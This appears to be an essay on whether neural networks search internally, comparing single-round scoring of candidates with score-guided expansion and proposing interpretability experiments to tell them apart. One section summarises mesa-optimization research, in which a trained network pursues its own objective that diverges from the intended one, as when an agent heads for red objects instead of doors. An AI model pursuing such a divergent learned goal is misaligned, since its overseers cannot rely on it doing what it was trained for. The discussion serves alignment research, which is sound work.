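# When does a neural network search? Scoring candidates once in parallel versus iterated expansion

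## Search inside a neural network: the background

A neural network that plays chess takes a board position as input and produces a move as output. Suppose 30 moves are legal. The network could map the position directly to one of them without considering the others, as an experienced player does when making the usual reply to a standard opening. It could represent all 30 moves, score them in parallel, and play the one with the highest score. Or it could score a few moves, then look further ahead from the best of them, at the opponent's replies and its own answers to those.

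Conventional chess programs have for decades looked ahead from the most promising moves, which is search by any definition, while recalling a stock reply is not. It is harder to classify a network that scores all 30 moves once and plays the highest-scoring one. This might be search, or it might be closer to recognition applied to 30 moves instead of one.

Engineers sometimes design a network to score all candidates at once. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes software for finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A user can choose a network that takes a state, a goal and one action and returns one value, or a network that takes only the state and the goal and returns values for every possible action in a single run. The package also offers policies, which are networks trained to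 match the distribution of actions that turned up during searches. A policy then samples an action from the distribution it has learned. A policy and an all-at-once scorer can both output one number per action, but the scorer's numbers estimate how good the actions are, while the policy's numbers reflect how often a search would have taken them.

With DeepXube, the designer knows which kind of network is running, but this is usually unknown for large networks. People choose the training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this specifies how a model learns but not what it learns. Finding out whether a trained network recalls, scores or explores requires examining the computation inside it.

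### How information moves through a transformer

Many of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word in a language model, and it can be a square of the board in a network for a board game. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, it produces a raw score for every token that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

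In a transformer, each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most researchers now use. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

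A standard layer makes two such additions, one from a component called attention and one from a component called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual streams as they enter layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Since layers only add to the stream, later layers can read whatever an early layer writes there, unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative. The vector is also long enough for different layers to store different things side by side. Elhage and colleagues put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. In the chess case, one layer could in principle write scores for several moves into the stream, and another could read and compare them.

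The MLP works at each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses the text "Fido is a" to explain why attention is needed. The position that holds "a" has to predict the next word, and from "a" alone almost anything could follow. The word "dog" becomes likely only with information from the position that holds "Fido".

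*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains for non-specialists how attention fetches information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a vector called a query from the stream at the current position. It also computes a key and a value for each position it can read. The key marks what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. A language model's heads read only the current position and earlier ones, but a network that receives a whole chessboard at once can let every square read every other.

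All this happens at every position simultaneously, and in many heads at each position, so a transformer could plausibly score many moves together. For example, it could represent 30 moves at different positions in the sequence, or as different directions within one stream.

There is a restriction, however, on what can feed into what. A head in layer 3 can read other positions only as they stand at layer 3, as Beckmann and Queloz note. It has no access to what layer 50 computed at an earlier position. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, write the rule as

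$$h_\ell^{(i)} = \mathrm{LayerBlock}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}^{(i)};\ h_{\ell-1}^{(0)}, \dots, h_{\ell-1}^{(i-1)}\big),$$

where $i$ is the position. What a language model computes at layer $\ell$ depends on the layer below, at the same position and at earlier ones, and on nothing higher up.

When a language model writes text one token at a time, its lower layers cannot read the upper layers' results for earlier tokens, which can seem wasteful because those results are already in memory. nostalgebraist explains that this restriction allows parallel training. The complete text already exists during training, so the hardware can process all positions at once, layer by layer. If layer 1 at one position had to wait for the top layer at the previous position, the hardware would have to process the positions in order, and training would lose most of its speed.

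If the chess network finishes scoring a set of moves at layer 40, layers 41 and above can use those scores in the same forward pass, but layer 10 cannot, at any position. Any further search from the best-scoring moves has to happen in the remaining layers, which limits the number of such steps in one pass. In a standard language model, scores from the top layers can affect the bottom layers only through the output, once the chosen token becomes part of the next input.

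### Generating, evaluating and selecting

The scoring network and the exploring network share a three-part template. The system generates candidates, which are options that it represents and could select. It evaluates them by computing a score for each, and these scores affect what it selects. Then it selects one.

The parts of a search are easier to see outside a neural network. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses a language model to write heuristics for a planner, a program that works out how to accomplish a task by breaking it into subtasks. A heuristic is a function that estimates which partial plans are worth pursuing. The researchers sent the model a batch of separate requests, twenty for Claude Opus 4.6, and used no results from one heuristic in requesting another. They discarded every heuristic that crashed, failed to parse, or ran out of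 memory or time. They tried the rest on a single training problem and kept the one with which the planner examined the fewest partial plans, breaking ties in favor of the shorter solution. They left a variant with iterative refinement for future work.

This example still fits the template, although its evaluation was fairly crude. In two of the planning domains, several heuristics tied on the training problem, so the scoring removed the broken candidates without really ranking the good ones. The planner that uses the winning heuristic does explore step by step, so the same system contains one round of scoring followed by a long exploration.

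NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, looked for what the standard search algorithms share. Their examples included Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game move by move and spends most of its effort on lines that have gone well so far, and A*, which finds routes by extending the partial path with the lowest estimated total cost. They also included processes that not everyone counts as search, such as evolution by natural selection. All of these tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations for a kind of iterative refinement. NicholasKees and janus compare this to what the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls selection, a process that can produce members of the space of solutions and get direct feedback on their quality. Demski's description is similar but doesn't mention iteration.

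They also measure search by how much it narrows the set of candidates. A process that finds one solution among $2^k$ candidates does $k$ bits of optimization, so choosing one of 30 chess moves takes $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. This measure is useful for comparing problems, but it does not help with the disputed case, because it is the same whether the network scored the 30 moves once or explored them one after another.

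Candidates need not be complete solutions. A chess player often looks for threats before looking for moves, since any good move has to deal with the threats. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a network might do something similar. A researcher who looked for a list of 30 moves in such a network would find none and might wrongly conclude that it generates no candidates.

### Optimizers that training produces

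Interest in whether networks search comes in large part from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that do well by an objective function, a measure of how good each element is. The system must represent that function explicitly. The elements can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or similar things. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone are not enough. A planning program that searches possible plans and picks those that do well is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues consider networks that classify images to be generally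 not optimizers either.

Mesa-optimization occurs when a training procedure searches for a network that performs a task well and finds one that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

Such a network is worrying because it has an objective of its own. Programmers specify the base objective, which training uses to judge the network, but not the mesa-objective, which the network uses to judge its candidates. Training favours any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training data, and more than one may do so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" work equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, an agent that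 learned the second objective will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Networks without any internal search also fail in unfamiliar situations. In this argument, the mesa-optimizer differs because it computes its behaviour from its objective each time it runs, so it should keep pursuing that objective in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this assumes search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. They also acknowledged that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one.

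They were more confident that training could favour networks that search, and they support this with a toy model. Suppose a network will face $N$ different situations, each of which calls for a different response, and suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total. Training can spend everything on tuning the responses, which gives each situation $P/N$ bits. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself whenever it runs, in which case each situation gets

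$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of internal search uses up 100 bits of training. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each situation 100 bits, while a network that does 5 bits of its own search gets only 55. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives 1 bit and the searching network gets 5.5. Search therefore helps more when the task is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications. It also ignores that a program that searches takes more computation to run than one that looks up a memorised answer, a point NicholasKees and janus stress. The formula doesn't depend on how the network produces its $x$ bits. Choosing among 30 moves takes roughly five bits, whether the network scores them in one round or several.

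In 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a trained network with a tree search written by programmers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that if a plain network could learn to play chess well without that help, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, at least within reasonable limits on computation. The paper's concrete picture of an optimizer is TreeQN, a network whose designers also built in a tree search. These examples lean towards exploration in steps, but the paper's definition specifies only a space, an objective and a search for high scores, not how the search proceeds.

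That wording is compatible with two thresholds for search. Under the lower one, a network searches if it represents several candidates, scores them and selects by score, even if it scores them all in a single round. Under the higher one, the scores of earlier candidates must also affect which candidates the network considers next. A chess network that scores its 30 moves in a single round and plays the highest-scoring one is therefore a candidate for mesa-optimization only under the lower threshold. Under the higher one it does not count as searching, like the image classifiers.

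## Scoring all candidates once versus letting scores choose the next ones

Suppose a system produces its candidates in batches. Let $x$ be the input, such as a chess position, and let $H_{t-1}$ be the history before batch $t$, meaning every earlier candidate together with its score. The next batch is then

$$C_t = G(x, H_{t-1}),$$

where $G$ stands for whatever procedure generates candidates. Before the first batch the history is empty, so $C_1$ depends on the input alone. Any random numbers that $G$ uses count as part of the input.

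In direct mapping, there are no candidates. The network turns the position into a move, as with the stock reply to an opening.

In one-shot scoring, there is a first batch and no second, as with the network that scores all 30 legal moves once.

Score-blind expansion generates candidates in several batches, building each batch from earlier candidates without using their scores. Breadth-first search does this by listing every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. Full-width look-ahead does the same in a game, to a set depth. With 30 options at each turn, looking three turns ahead produces 27,000 final positions, and the program visits all of them however bad some of the early moves look.

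In score-guided expansion, earlier scores affect which candidates come next. Formally, there must be two possible histories $H$ and $H'$ that contain the same candidates and differ only in their scores, such that

$$G(x, H) \neq G(x, H').$$

Hill climbing is the simplest example of letting scores choose the next candidates. The program scores the neighbours of its current position, moves to the best one, and scores the neighbours of that. If a different neighbour had scored best, the program would have looked at different positions next. A* and Monte Carlo tree search also use scores to decide what to extend next. NicholasKees and janus observe that both can take a new target, which changes how they narrow the options. In A*, the target is a location, and the program scores routes by their estimated distance from it.

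The definition requires only that some change in the scores would change the next step, though many changes would not. For example, if one route in A* scores far better than the rest, a slightly worse estimate for the tenth-best route doesn't change which route A* expands next.

### Rounds of evaluation

Computer scientists have a closely related measure called adaptivity. *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) considers algorithms that can learn about a function only by querying it for its value at chosen inputs. An algorithm is $r$-adaptive if it makes its queries in $r$ rounds, where each query can depend only on answers from earlier rounds.

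One-shot scoring and full-width look-ahead both have one round by this measure. Full-width look-ahead takes several steps to generate its 27,000 positions, but the positions don't depend on any scores, so the program can generate them all first and then score them together. A score-guided program can't postpone its scoring this way, because the first scores determine what it generates next.

The program still has to turn 27,000 scores into a choice among 30 moves, which it does by passing values back up the tree. For each position after the opponent's reply, it takes the best score among its own 30 answers. For each of its first moves, it then takes the worst of those values, since a good opponent would choose the reply that leads there. Finally, it picks the first move with the best resulting value. These steps have to happen in order because each uses the results of the one before, but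 none adds a position to the tree.

Balkanski and Singer make the same distinction when they compare adaptivity with depth, the longest chain of dependent operations in a parallel computation. Depth includes operations that are not queries, such as finding a maximum. Comparing 30 scores in pairs, then the winners in pairs, and so on takes five steps. Course notes from the University of Delaware list a one-step method that compares every score with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of scores.

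A long chain of computation on scores inside a network is weak evidence that the scores determine which candidates are expanded, because the network could be passing values back through a tree that it had already built without using any scores.

### When extra rounds save work

Suppose a program has gone through 1,024 versions, and an engineer wants to find the one that introduced a fault. Every later version has the same fault, so testing a version shows whether that version or an earlier one introduced it.

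With enough computers, the engineer can do this in one round, but it takes 1,023 tests. To tell whether the fault arrived in version 500 or version 501, someone has to test version 500 itself, and the same applies to every other neighbouring pair. With several rounds, each round can concentrate on the stretch that the previous one left open. If the engineer runs $k$ tests per round, spaced evenly, they cut the remaining stretch into $k+1$ parts, and the results show which part contains the fault. After $r$ rounds the tests can distinguish $(k+1)^r$ positions, so the engineer needs

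$$(k+1)^r \geq 1024.$$

| Rounds | Tests per round | Parts per round | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 32 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Adding a second round accounts for most of the saving in tests. Going from five rounds to ten saves only five more tests but doubles the waiting time. If each test takes an hour, the engineer can get the answer in one hour with 1,023 machines, two hours with 31, or ten hours with one.

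The algorithm is standard, and Comenius University's *p-ary search* describes it as binary search generalized to $p$ processors, with a running time proportional to $\log n / \log p$ for a list of $n$ items. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) found that this many steps suffice if the processors can read the same memory cell simultaneously. Because the denominator is the logarithm of $p$, halving the number of steps requires roughly squaring the number of processors.

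Testing in rounds doesn't always save work, however. Suppose the engineer has 1,024 unrelated designs and wants the one with the highest score. One design's score gives no information about the others, so any untested design could be the best. The engineer has to test all 1,024 and might as well do it in one round. A chess network that scores 30 moves would be in the same situation if one move's score gave no information about the others.

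Using multiple rounds also saves no tests when the available tests are good enough. If the versions are numbered from 0 to 1,023, each number has ten binary digits. If the engineer could test whether each digit of the faulty version's number is 1, ten tests in a single round would identify the version, which is as few as the ten-round method needs. Each digit test halves the possibilities whatever the other answers are, whereas testing version 500 splits them usefully only if the fault is near that version.

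Group testing makes it possible to test for a single digit of an item's number, because one test can cover many items at once. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes a scheme called SAFFRON that uses such tests to find defective items. To find one defective item among 1,024, it numbers the items in binary. The first test pools all items whose number begins with 1, the second pools those with 1 as their second digit, and so on. SAFFRON adds ten more tests with the 0s and 1s swapped. If exactly ten of the 20 tests are positive, the group contains exactly one defective item, and the first ten results give its number. If more than ten are positive, there are at least two defective items, and the results mix their digits.

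A problem may seem to need score-guided expansion only because we assume a particular kind of evaluation. We can't infer how many rounds a network used just from knowing that it found one option among 1,024.

### What is known about rounds in general

Group testing often needs only one or two rounds. The problem dates from the 1940s, when the US army wanted to screen recruits for syphilis with fewer blood tests. A test on a pool of mixed samples is positive if anyone in the pool is infected. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recruits are infected. There are $\binom{10000}{100}$ possible sets of infected recruits and each test gives one bit, so identifying the right set with certainty takes at least about 800 tests, regardless of the number of rounds.

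Robert Dorfman's original 1943 scheme has two rounds. It would test 1,000 pools of ten recruits and then test everyone in the positive pools individually, for at most 2,000 tests. Methods that repeatedly split positive pools in half come close to the lower bound but need many rounds.

The number of tests needed in one round depends on whether a small chance of error is acceptable. A simple way to guarantee the right answer is to design the pools so that every healthy recruit is in at least one negative pool, whichever 100 recruits are infected. Bounds that Aldridge and colleagues report imply that this takes at least 8,800 tests, not many fewer than the 10,000 needed to test every recruit individually. More generally, the number of tests needed to guarantee the right answer in one round grows at least as fast as the square of the number infected, until individual testing becomes the better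 option. If a small chance of error is acceptable, one round needs no more tests, to leading order, than any number of rounds, provided the number infected grows no faster than about $n^{0.409}$ in a population of $n$.

*Optimal group testing* (2019) shows that a second round is enough to reach the minimum number of tests when infections are more common than that. In the two-round method that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the first round identifies nearly the right set of infected people. The second tests each suspect individually to clear anyone wrongly included, and searches everyone else for the few infected people the first round missed. The second round takes few tests because few mistakes remain.

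Other problems need more rounds. Balkanski and Singer study how to choose $k$ items out of $n$ when each item adds less value the more items are already in the set. For example, people chosen to spread a piece of news through a social network have overlapping audiences. The candidates are whole sets, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 people from 1,000. Scoring every set in one round would solve the problem in principle, so Balkanski and Singer limit the number of sets scored per round to a polynomial in $n$, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

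The usual greedy method adds whichever item increases the value most and repeats this for $k$ rounds, reaching at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. No algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value in a single round. Balkanski and Singer proved that the number of rounds needed for such a guarantee grows roughly as $\log n$, and they gave an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to one third of the best value in about that many rounds. In each round, it either discards items that add little to a random set or commits to the best of many randomly drawn groups of items. *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization without Loss in Approximation* (Singer, 2018) raised the guarantee to nearly 63%, still with a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$.

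To prove that fewer rounds fail, Balkanski and Singer construct functions in which the best items lie hidden beneath several layers of decoys, each layer smaller than the one before. A query on a large set returns the same value whatever the set contains, so it gives no information about the layers. A small set is very unlikely to contain enough items from the inner layers for a query to distinguish them from the best items. In each round, an algorithm can identify only the outermost remaining layer. It can then leave those items out of its next queries and detect the layer beneath. More queries in the first round don't help unless there are exponentially many.

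In some continuous problems, parallel queries help even less. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski (2018) studies how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in $n$ dimensions that may have sharp creases. Even with polynomially many queries per round, no algorithm with fewer than about $n^{1/3}$ rounds converges faster than algorithms that make one query at a time.

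These results apply to worst cases and to algorithms that get information about the function only from their queries. A trained network has usually learned a lot about its problem beforehand. This may include where good candidates tend to be, so the network may need fewer rounds than the theory suggests, or none.

Hill climbing on a graph shows how a system can use fewer rounds by scoring more candidates in each. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) describes a standard method: score a random sample of points, start from the best, and keep moving to the best neighbour until no neighbour is better. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026) adapts this method to a limited number of rounds. In each round after the first, the algorithm scores every point within distance $r+1$ of the current one, so it can then take $r$ steps without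 scoring more points.

The number of points to score grows quickly with $r$. Suppose every point has three neighbours and the graph branches like a tree. Nine steps of ordinary hill climbing score 22 points. To cover the same nine steps in one round, the algorithm has to score all 3,070 points within distance 10. That round is one-shot scoring, because the algorithm fixes the points before computing any of their scores. It then reads off the same path that hill climbing would have taken.

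### Borderline cases

Random search draws candidates from a fixed distribution, scores them one by one, and might stop at the first that is good enough. Earlier scores affect whether the program reaches the fiftieth candidate, but not what that candidate would be. Taken literally, the definition still makes this score-guided, because a high score leaves the next batch empty. It therefore seems better to ignore stopping and compare batches only where both score histories lead to another batch. Random search then amounts to scoring one list of candidates in instalments.

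Stopping once a good item is found saves some work. If one item in a list of $n$ is good and the program scores the list in $r$ equal batches, it scores $n(r+1)/(2r)$ items on average. For 1,024 items, the average is 1,024 with one batch, 768 with two, and about 512 when the program checks them one at a time. Stopping therefore saves at most about half the work, whereas ten rounds cut the work a hundredfold in the faulty-version example.

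Beam search, a common way to generate text, extends several partial sentences at once and keeps only the best few at each step. Its expansion is score-guided because the scores determine which sentences it extends next. If it keeps two, for example, raising the third-best sentence's score enough to put it in second place would cause the program to extend that sentence instead. If the beam is wide enough to keep every partial sentence, the scores no longer affect which ones are extended, and the same program becomes breadth-first search. Whether beam search is score-guided therefore depends on its settings and the size of the problem as well as its code.

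Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip positions that can't affect its choice. Say the program is comparing moves A, B and C, and has found that A is worth 3 even against the best reply. It then finds a reply to B that makes B worth at most 2. B is now worse than A whatever the other replies are worth, so the program skips them and goes on to C. If that first reply had scored 5 instead, the program would have looked at B's second reply next. Alpha-beta is score-guided because the score of one candidate affects which candidate the program looks at next.

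Alpha-beta and full-width look-ahead arrive at moves of the same value, but they belong in different classes because alpha-beta uses earlier scores to decide which positions to skip. A* also visits only some of the routes on a map, using scores to choose them. Two programs can therefore play identically and still differ in whether scores guide their search, so the quality of a network's moves can't establish which pattern it follows.

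An evolutionary algorithm creates a population of candidates, scores them, and produces the next generation by altering the best. If it stops after one generation and returns the best candidate, it has done one-shot scoring. If it produces a second generation, it is score-guided, because the first generation's scores determine which candidates it alters to make the second.

In practice generations can overlap. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, lets the user set how many programs it generates and evaluates simultaneously. At a setting of 1, each new program can build on the result of the last. At 13 to 30, most programs are started without using one another's results. If a run produces 300 programs, a setting of 1 gives a chain of 300, while a setting of 30 gives about ten rounds. Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve recommends a single chain for closing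 in on one solution, and 15 to 25 simultaneous programs for problems with many misleading local optima. So more rounds are not always better, even when the total number of evaluations stays the same.

### A test for networks

Anyone can tell whether a program's $G$ uses the scores by reading the code, but for a trained network, researchers have to intervene. They can alter the internal score of an early candidate, leave everything else alone, and check whether different candidates appear later in the computation.

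Suppose layer 10 of a chess network holds scores for moves A and B, with A ahead, and layer 20 represents some replies to A but none to B. Researchers swap the two scores at layer 10 and run the remaining layers. If the network expands whichever move scores highest, replies to B should appear at layer 20 and replies to A should weaken. If it scores all candidates once, the swap should not cause this change.

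| Pattern | Does the chosen move change? | Do later candidates change? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | There is no score to alter | There are no candidates |
| One-shot scoring | Yes | There are no later candidates |
| Score-blind expansion | Yes, if the altered score affects the choice | No |
| Score-guided expansion | Often | Yes |

The experiment depends on finding the scores. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the property. For example, NicholasKees and janus note that a probe for king safety in a chess network might be detecting how many pieces are on the board. Researchers therefore first need to check whether altering the supposed score changes the chosen move. If it never does, the number is not a score in the sense used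 here.

Altering a score may also damage the network. NicholasKees and janus ask what it would mean to make a network treat the king as safe without affecting everything else that depends on king safety. If a crude edit disrupts layer 20, the candidates there will change for reasons unrelated to search. To rule this out, researchers can make edits of equal size to unrelated activations at the same layer and positions. Some of these edits should be along random directions, and others should alter features that the network has been shown to use, because edits along random directions may have little effect. If the unrelated edits change the later candidates as often as the edits to the score do, the result shows only that the network is fragile.

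If scores choose which moves the network expands, raising B's score should bring in replies to B in particular, and lowering it again should remove them. Random damage is unlikely to have this effect. Researchers can help keep the edited activations within their normal range by taking the replacement score from another position in which the network preferred B. They should then check that the edit did not change which moves the network represents as A and B, since the vector that encodes how good a move is may also encode which move it is.

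Passing values back up a tree can produce a false positive. Suppose the network performs full-width look-ahead and represents replies to both moves throughout. Lowering a score then changes the values that later layers compute and which line looks best. A probe for "the line that the network prefers" would register a change even though the network still represents the same positions. The probe at layer 20 therefore has to detect whether a position is represented at all, regardless of its value.

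A negative result can also be misleading. The edit may have been too small to change the ranking, or it may have come after the network had used the score. The network may also keep a second copy of the score elsewhere. As NicholasKees and janus warn, such an experiment can only find candidates in the format its probes detect, so a probe for moves would miss later candidates that are threats.

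## Does a single round of scoring count as search?

Suppose researchers run this experiment on a chess network and find that it scores its 30 legal moves once and plays the highest-scoring one. They would know how it chooses a move but could still disagree about whether it searches. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means, but it affects whether the arguments about mesa-optimization apply to this network.

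Definitions and ordinary usage favor counting a single round of scoring as search. The arguments for requiring earlier scores to affect later candidates mostly concern what makes search powerful, and systems that score everything once sometimes have the same advantages.

### What the definitions require

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer doesn't specify an order of evaluation, so one round of scoring should be enough to count as search. The chess network has a space of 30 moves. If its scores measure how good each move is, it arguably also has an explicit objective, and it picks the move that scores highest on it.

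This argument is weak because the definition itself contains the word "searching", and anyone who believes that search takes several rounds can read that requirement into it. The examples don't settle the matter either. They include planning programs, which could pick a plan in one round, and learning algorithms, which improve a network's weights in small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Critics of the lower threshold add that it would count every image classifier as performing search, since a classifier scores each label and outputs the one with the highest score.

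*Selection vs Control*, which Abram Demski wrote in response to this definition, divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can construct any element of its search space and gets direct feedback on how good that element is. Trying one element doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile steers as it flies, but it can't try several flights and keep the best.

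The chess network fits the description of selection fairly well. It considers moves without making them, and only the move it plays affects the game. Its scores are estimates and may be wrong, but Demski counts game-tree search as selection even though it also relies on approximate evaluations. Demski also describes a range of cases that differ in how hard it is to evaluate an option. At one extreme, evaluation is infeasible and the system has to commit to one option without evaluating it, which is pure control. At the other, evaluation is easy enough that the system can check every option and output the best.

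Selection, as Demski describes it, doesn't require iteration, although someone who favours the higher threshold can point out that the typical selection process constructs an element, gets feedback, and tries again, often many times. Demski's most basic example is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others in a single pass. A filter can optimize only to a limited extent because it allows only one iteration, while natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats.

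Demski also points out that a good search algorithm is good at choosing what to evaluate next. This is itself a control problem, because the processing power used for each evaluation can't be recovered. If that is right, score-guided expansion adds control to one-shot scoring so that selection takes less computation. A person who equates search with selection should therefore accept the lower threshold. However, Demski describes selection and control as clusters of examples, without a formal definition, and ends by saying he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

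### The same evaluations on a different schedule

A second argument for the lower threshold starts with a program that has one processor. It goes through the 30 moves in order, scores each one, and remembers the best so far. Programmers call this brute-force search. With 30 processors, the program could score all the moves simultaneously. It would evaluate the same moves with the same function and play the same move. If the one-processor program searches, and extra processors can't stop a program from searching, then the 30-processor program searches too.

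The number of processors does not seem to matter to whether scoring counts as search. The one-processor program carries the best score forward from each move to the next, so it contains a chain of dependent steps. That chain affects only which move the program keeps, because the list of moves is fixed regardless of the scores.

Defenders of the higher threshold do better to deny that the one-processor program searches. On this view, "brute-force search" is a loose name for what people do when they have no real search algorithm. The position is consistent but awkward, because it also excludes breadth-first search, which textbooks use to introduce the subject and which generates its candidates without using scores.

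Chess programs pose a similar problem for the higher threshold. It counts full-width look-ahead as search only if the program also uses alpha-beta pruning, which lets it examine fewer positions. The program finds a move of the same value with or without pruning, and few chess programmers would say that it searches only when it prunes.

The defender could weaken the requirement so that a system need only build new candidates from earlier ones in several steps, whether or not it uses scores to do so. Breadth-first search and full-width look-ahead would then count as search, while the network that scores 30 moves still would not. But the requirement would no longer be about feedback from scores. Full-width look-ahead differs from the 30-move scorer in representing what could happen after each move. That may well be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is a reason to think look-ahead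 matters, regardless of the number of rounds.

### How engineers and economists use the word

Engineers who train a network choose settings such as the size of each update to the weights. In grid search, they might list five values for one setting and four for another, train a network with each of the 20 combinations, and keep the best. In random search, they draw the combinations at random. Teams with enough machines run all the combinations at once, and they still call it search. Best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a scoring program picks one, also scores its candidates in a single round. But its usual name contains "sampling" instead of "search", so it is weaker evidence that people call this kind of procedure search.

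Economists have used "search" for a single round since Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which applied the word to a buyer canvassing several sellers to find a good price. In its simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who canvasses one seller pays $2.50 on average. Canvassing two lowers the expected lowest price to $2.25, and canvassing three lowers it to $2.125.

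Stigler also reports that 27 Chicago dealers quoted an average of $2,436 for the same Chevrolet in February 1959, with a standard deviation of $42. If such prices follow a normal distribution, asking a second dealer saves about $24 on average, a third saves another $12, and a tenth saves about $2. A buyer whose time and travel cost $10 per dealer should therefore ask three. The buyer can choose the three dealers before hearing any price, collect one quote from each, and buy from the cheapest, which is one-shot scoring with three candidates.

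McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, described a different procedure. An unemployed worker receives job offers one at a time and has to accept or reject each as it comes. If each offer costs $c$ to obtain and offers are independent draws from a distribution with density $\varphi$, the best policy is to accept the first offer worth at least $\varepsilon$, where

$$c = \int_{\varepsilon}^{\infty} (x - \varepsilon)\,\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

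The right-hand side is the worker's expected gain from one more offer when they already hold one worth $\varepsilon$. At the critical value, this gain equals the cost.

For example, suppose offers are spread evenly between $50,000 and $100,000 and each costs $1,000 to obtain. The critical value is $90,000. One offer in five is at least that good, so the worker needs five offers on average and ends up with an expected $90,000 after costs. A worker who had to fix the number of offers in advance would do best with six and end up with an expected $86,900 or so after costs.

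McCall's worker doesn't search in the stricter sense, because the worker's advantage comes entirely from stopping at the right time. A poor offer makes the worker continue, but it doesn't affect what the next employer offers. McCall also outlines a version in which the worker doesn't know the distribution of offers and learns about it along the way. A run of poor offers can then lower the worker's standards, but it still doesn't change which offers come next. The definition of score-guided expansion sets stopping aside, and without it the worker is just drawing random candidates one at a time. Neither economic model meets the stricter definition, though economists call both search.

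Later economists have grouped the two models together. *Search Intensity in Experiments* (Harrison and Morgan, 1990) lists the strategies that theorists usually consider, including taking a single sample of whatever size the searcher chooses and taking any number of samples of size one. *Optimal Search* (Morgan and Manning, 1985) studies searchers who can choose both the number of periods and how many options to sample in each. Stigler's buyer and McCall's worker are special cases of this problem.

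Economists have argued about which model describes real people. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, recount that most economists writing on search came to prefer the sequential model, because a buyer who planned to visit three shops will have trouble sticking to the plan if a fourth visit still looks worthwhile. Yet the fixed-sample model fit their data on online shopping better. Whether shoppers continued looking didn't depend on the prices they had already seen, and the pattern of their returns to earlier shops didn't fit the sequential model. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, explain that a searcher who follows the best sequential rule, and whose situation doesn't change, never accepts an offer after rejecting it.

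Economists disagreed about which kind of search shoppers do, but they did not take the fixed-sample model's success to mean that shoppers don't search. Their usage can't settle the question for neural networks, though, because they needed a word for spending time or money to learn something, such as a price or a wage. A network that scores 30 moves isn't gathering information from outside. People also speak of searching the web or for lost keys. Calling a single round of scoring "search" is therefore not a misuse of the word, but that doesn't mean one round and many rounds are alike in the ways that concern alignment researchers.

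### Why the familiar algorithms iterate

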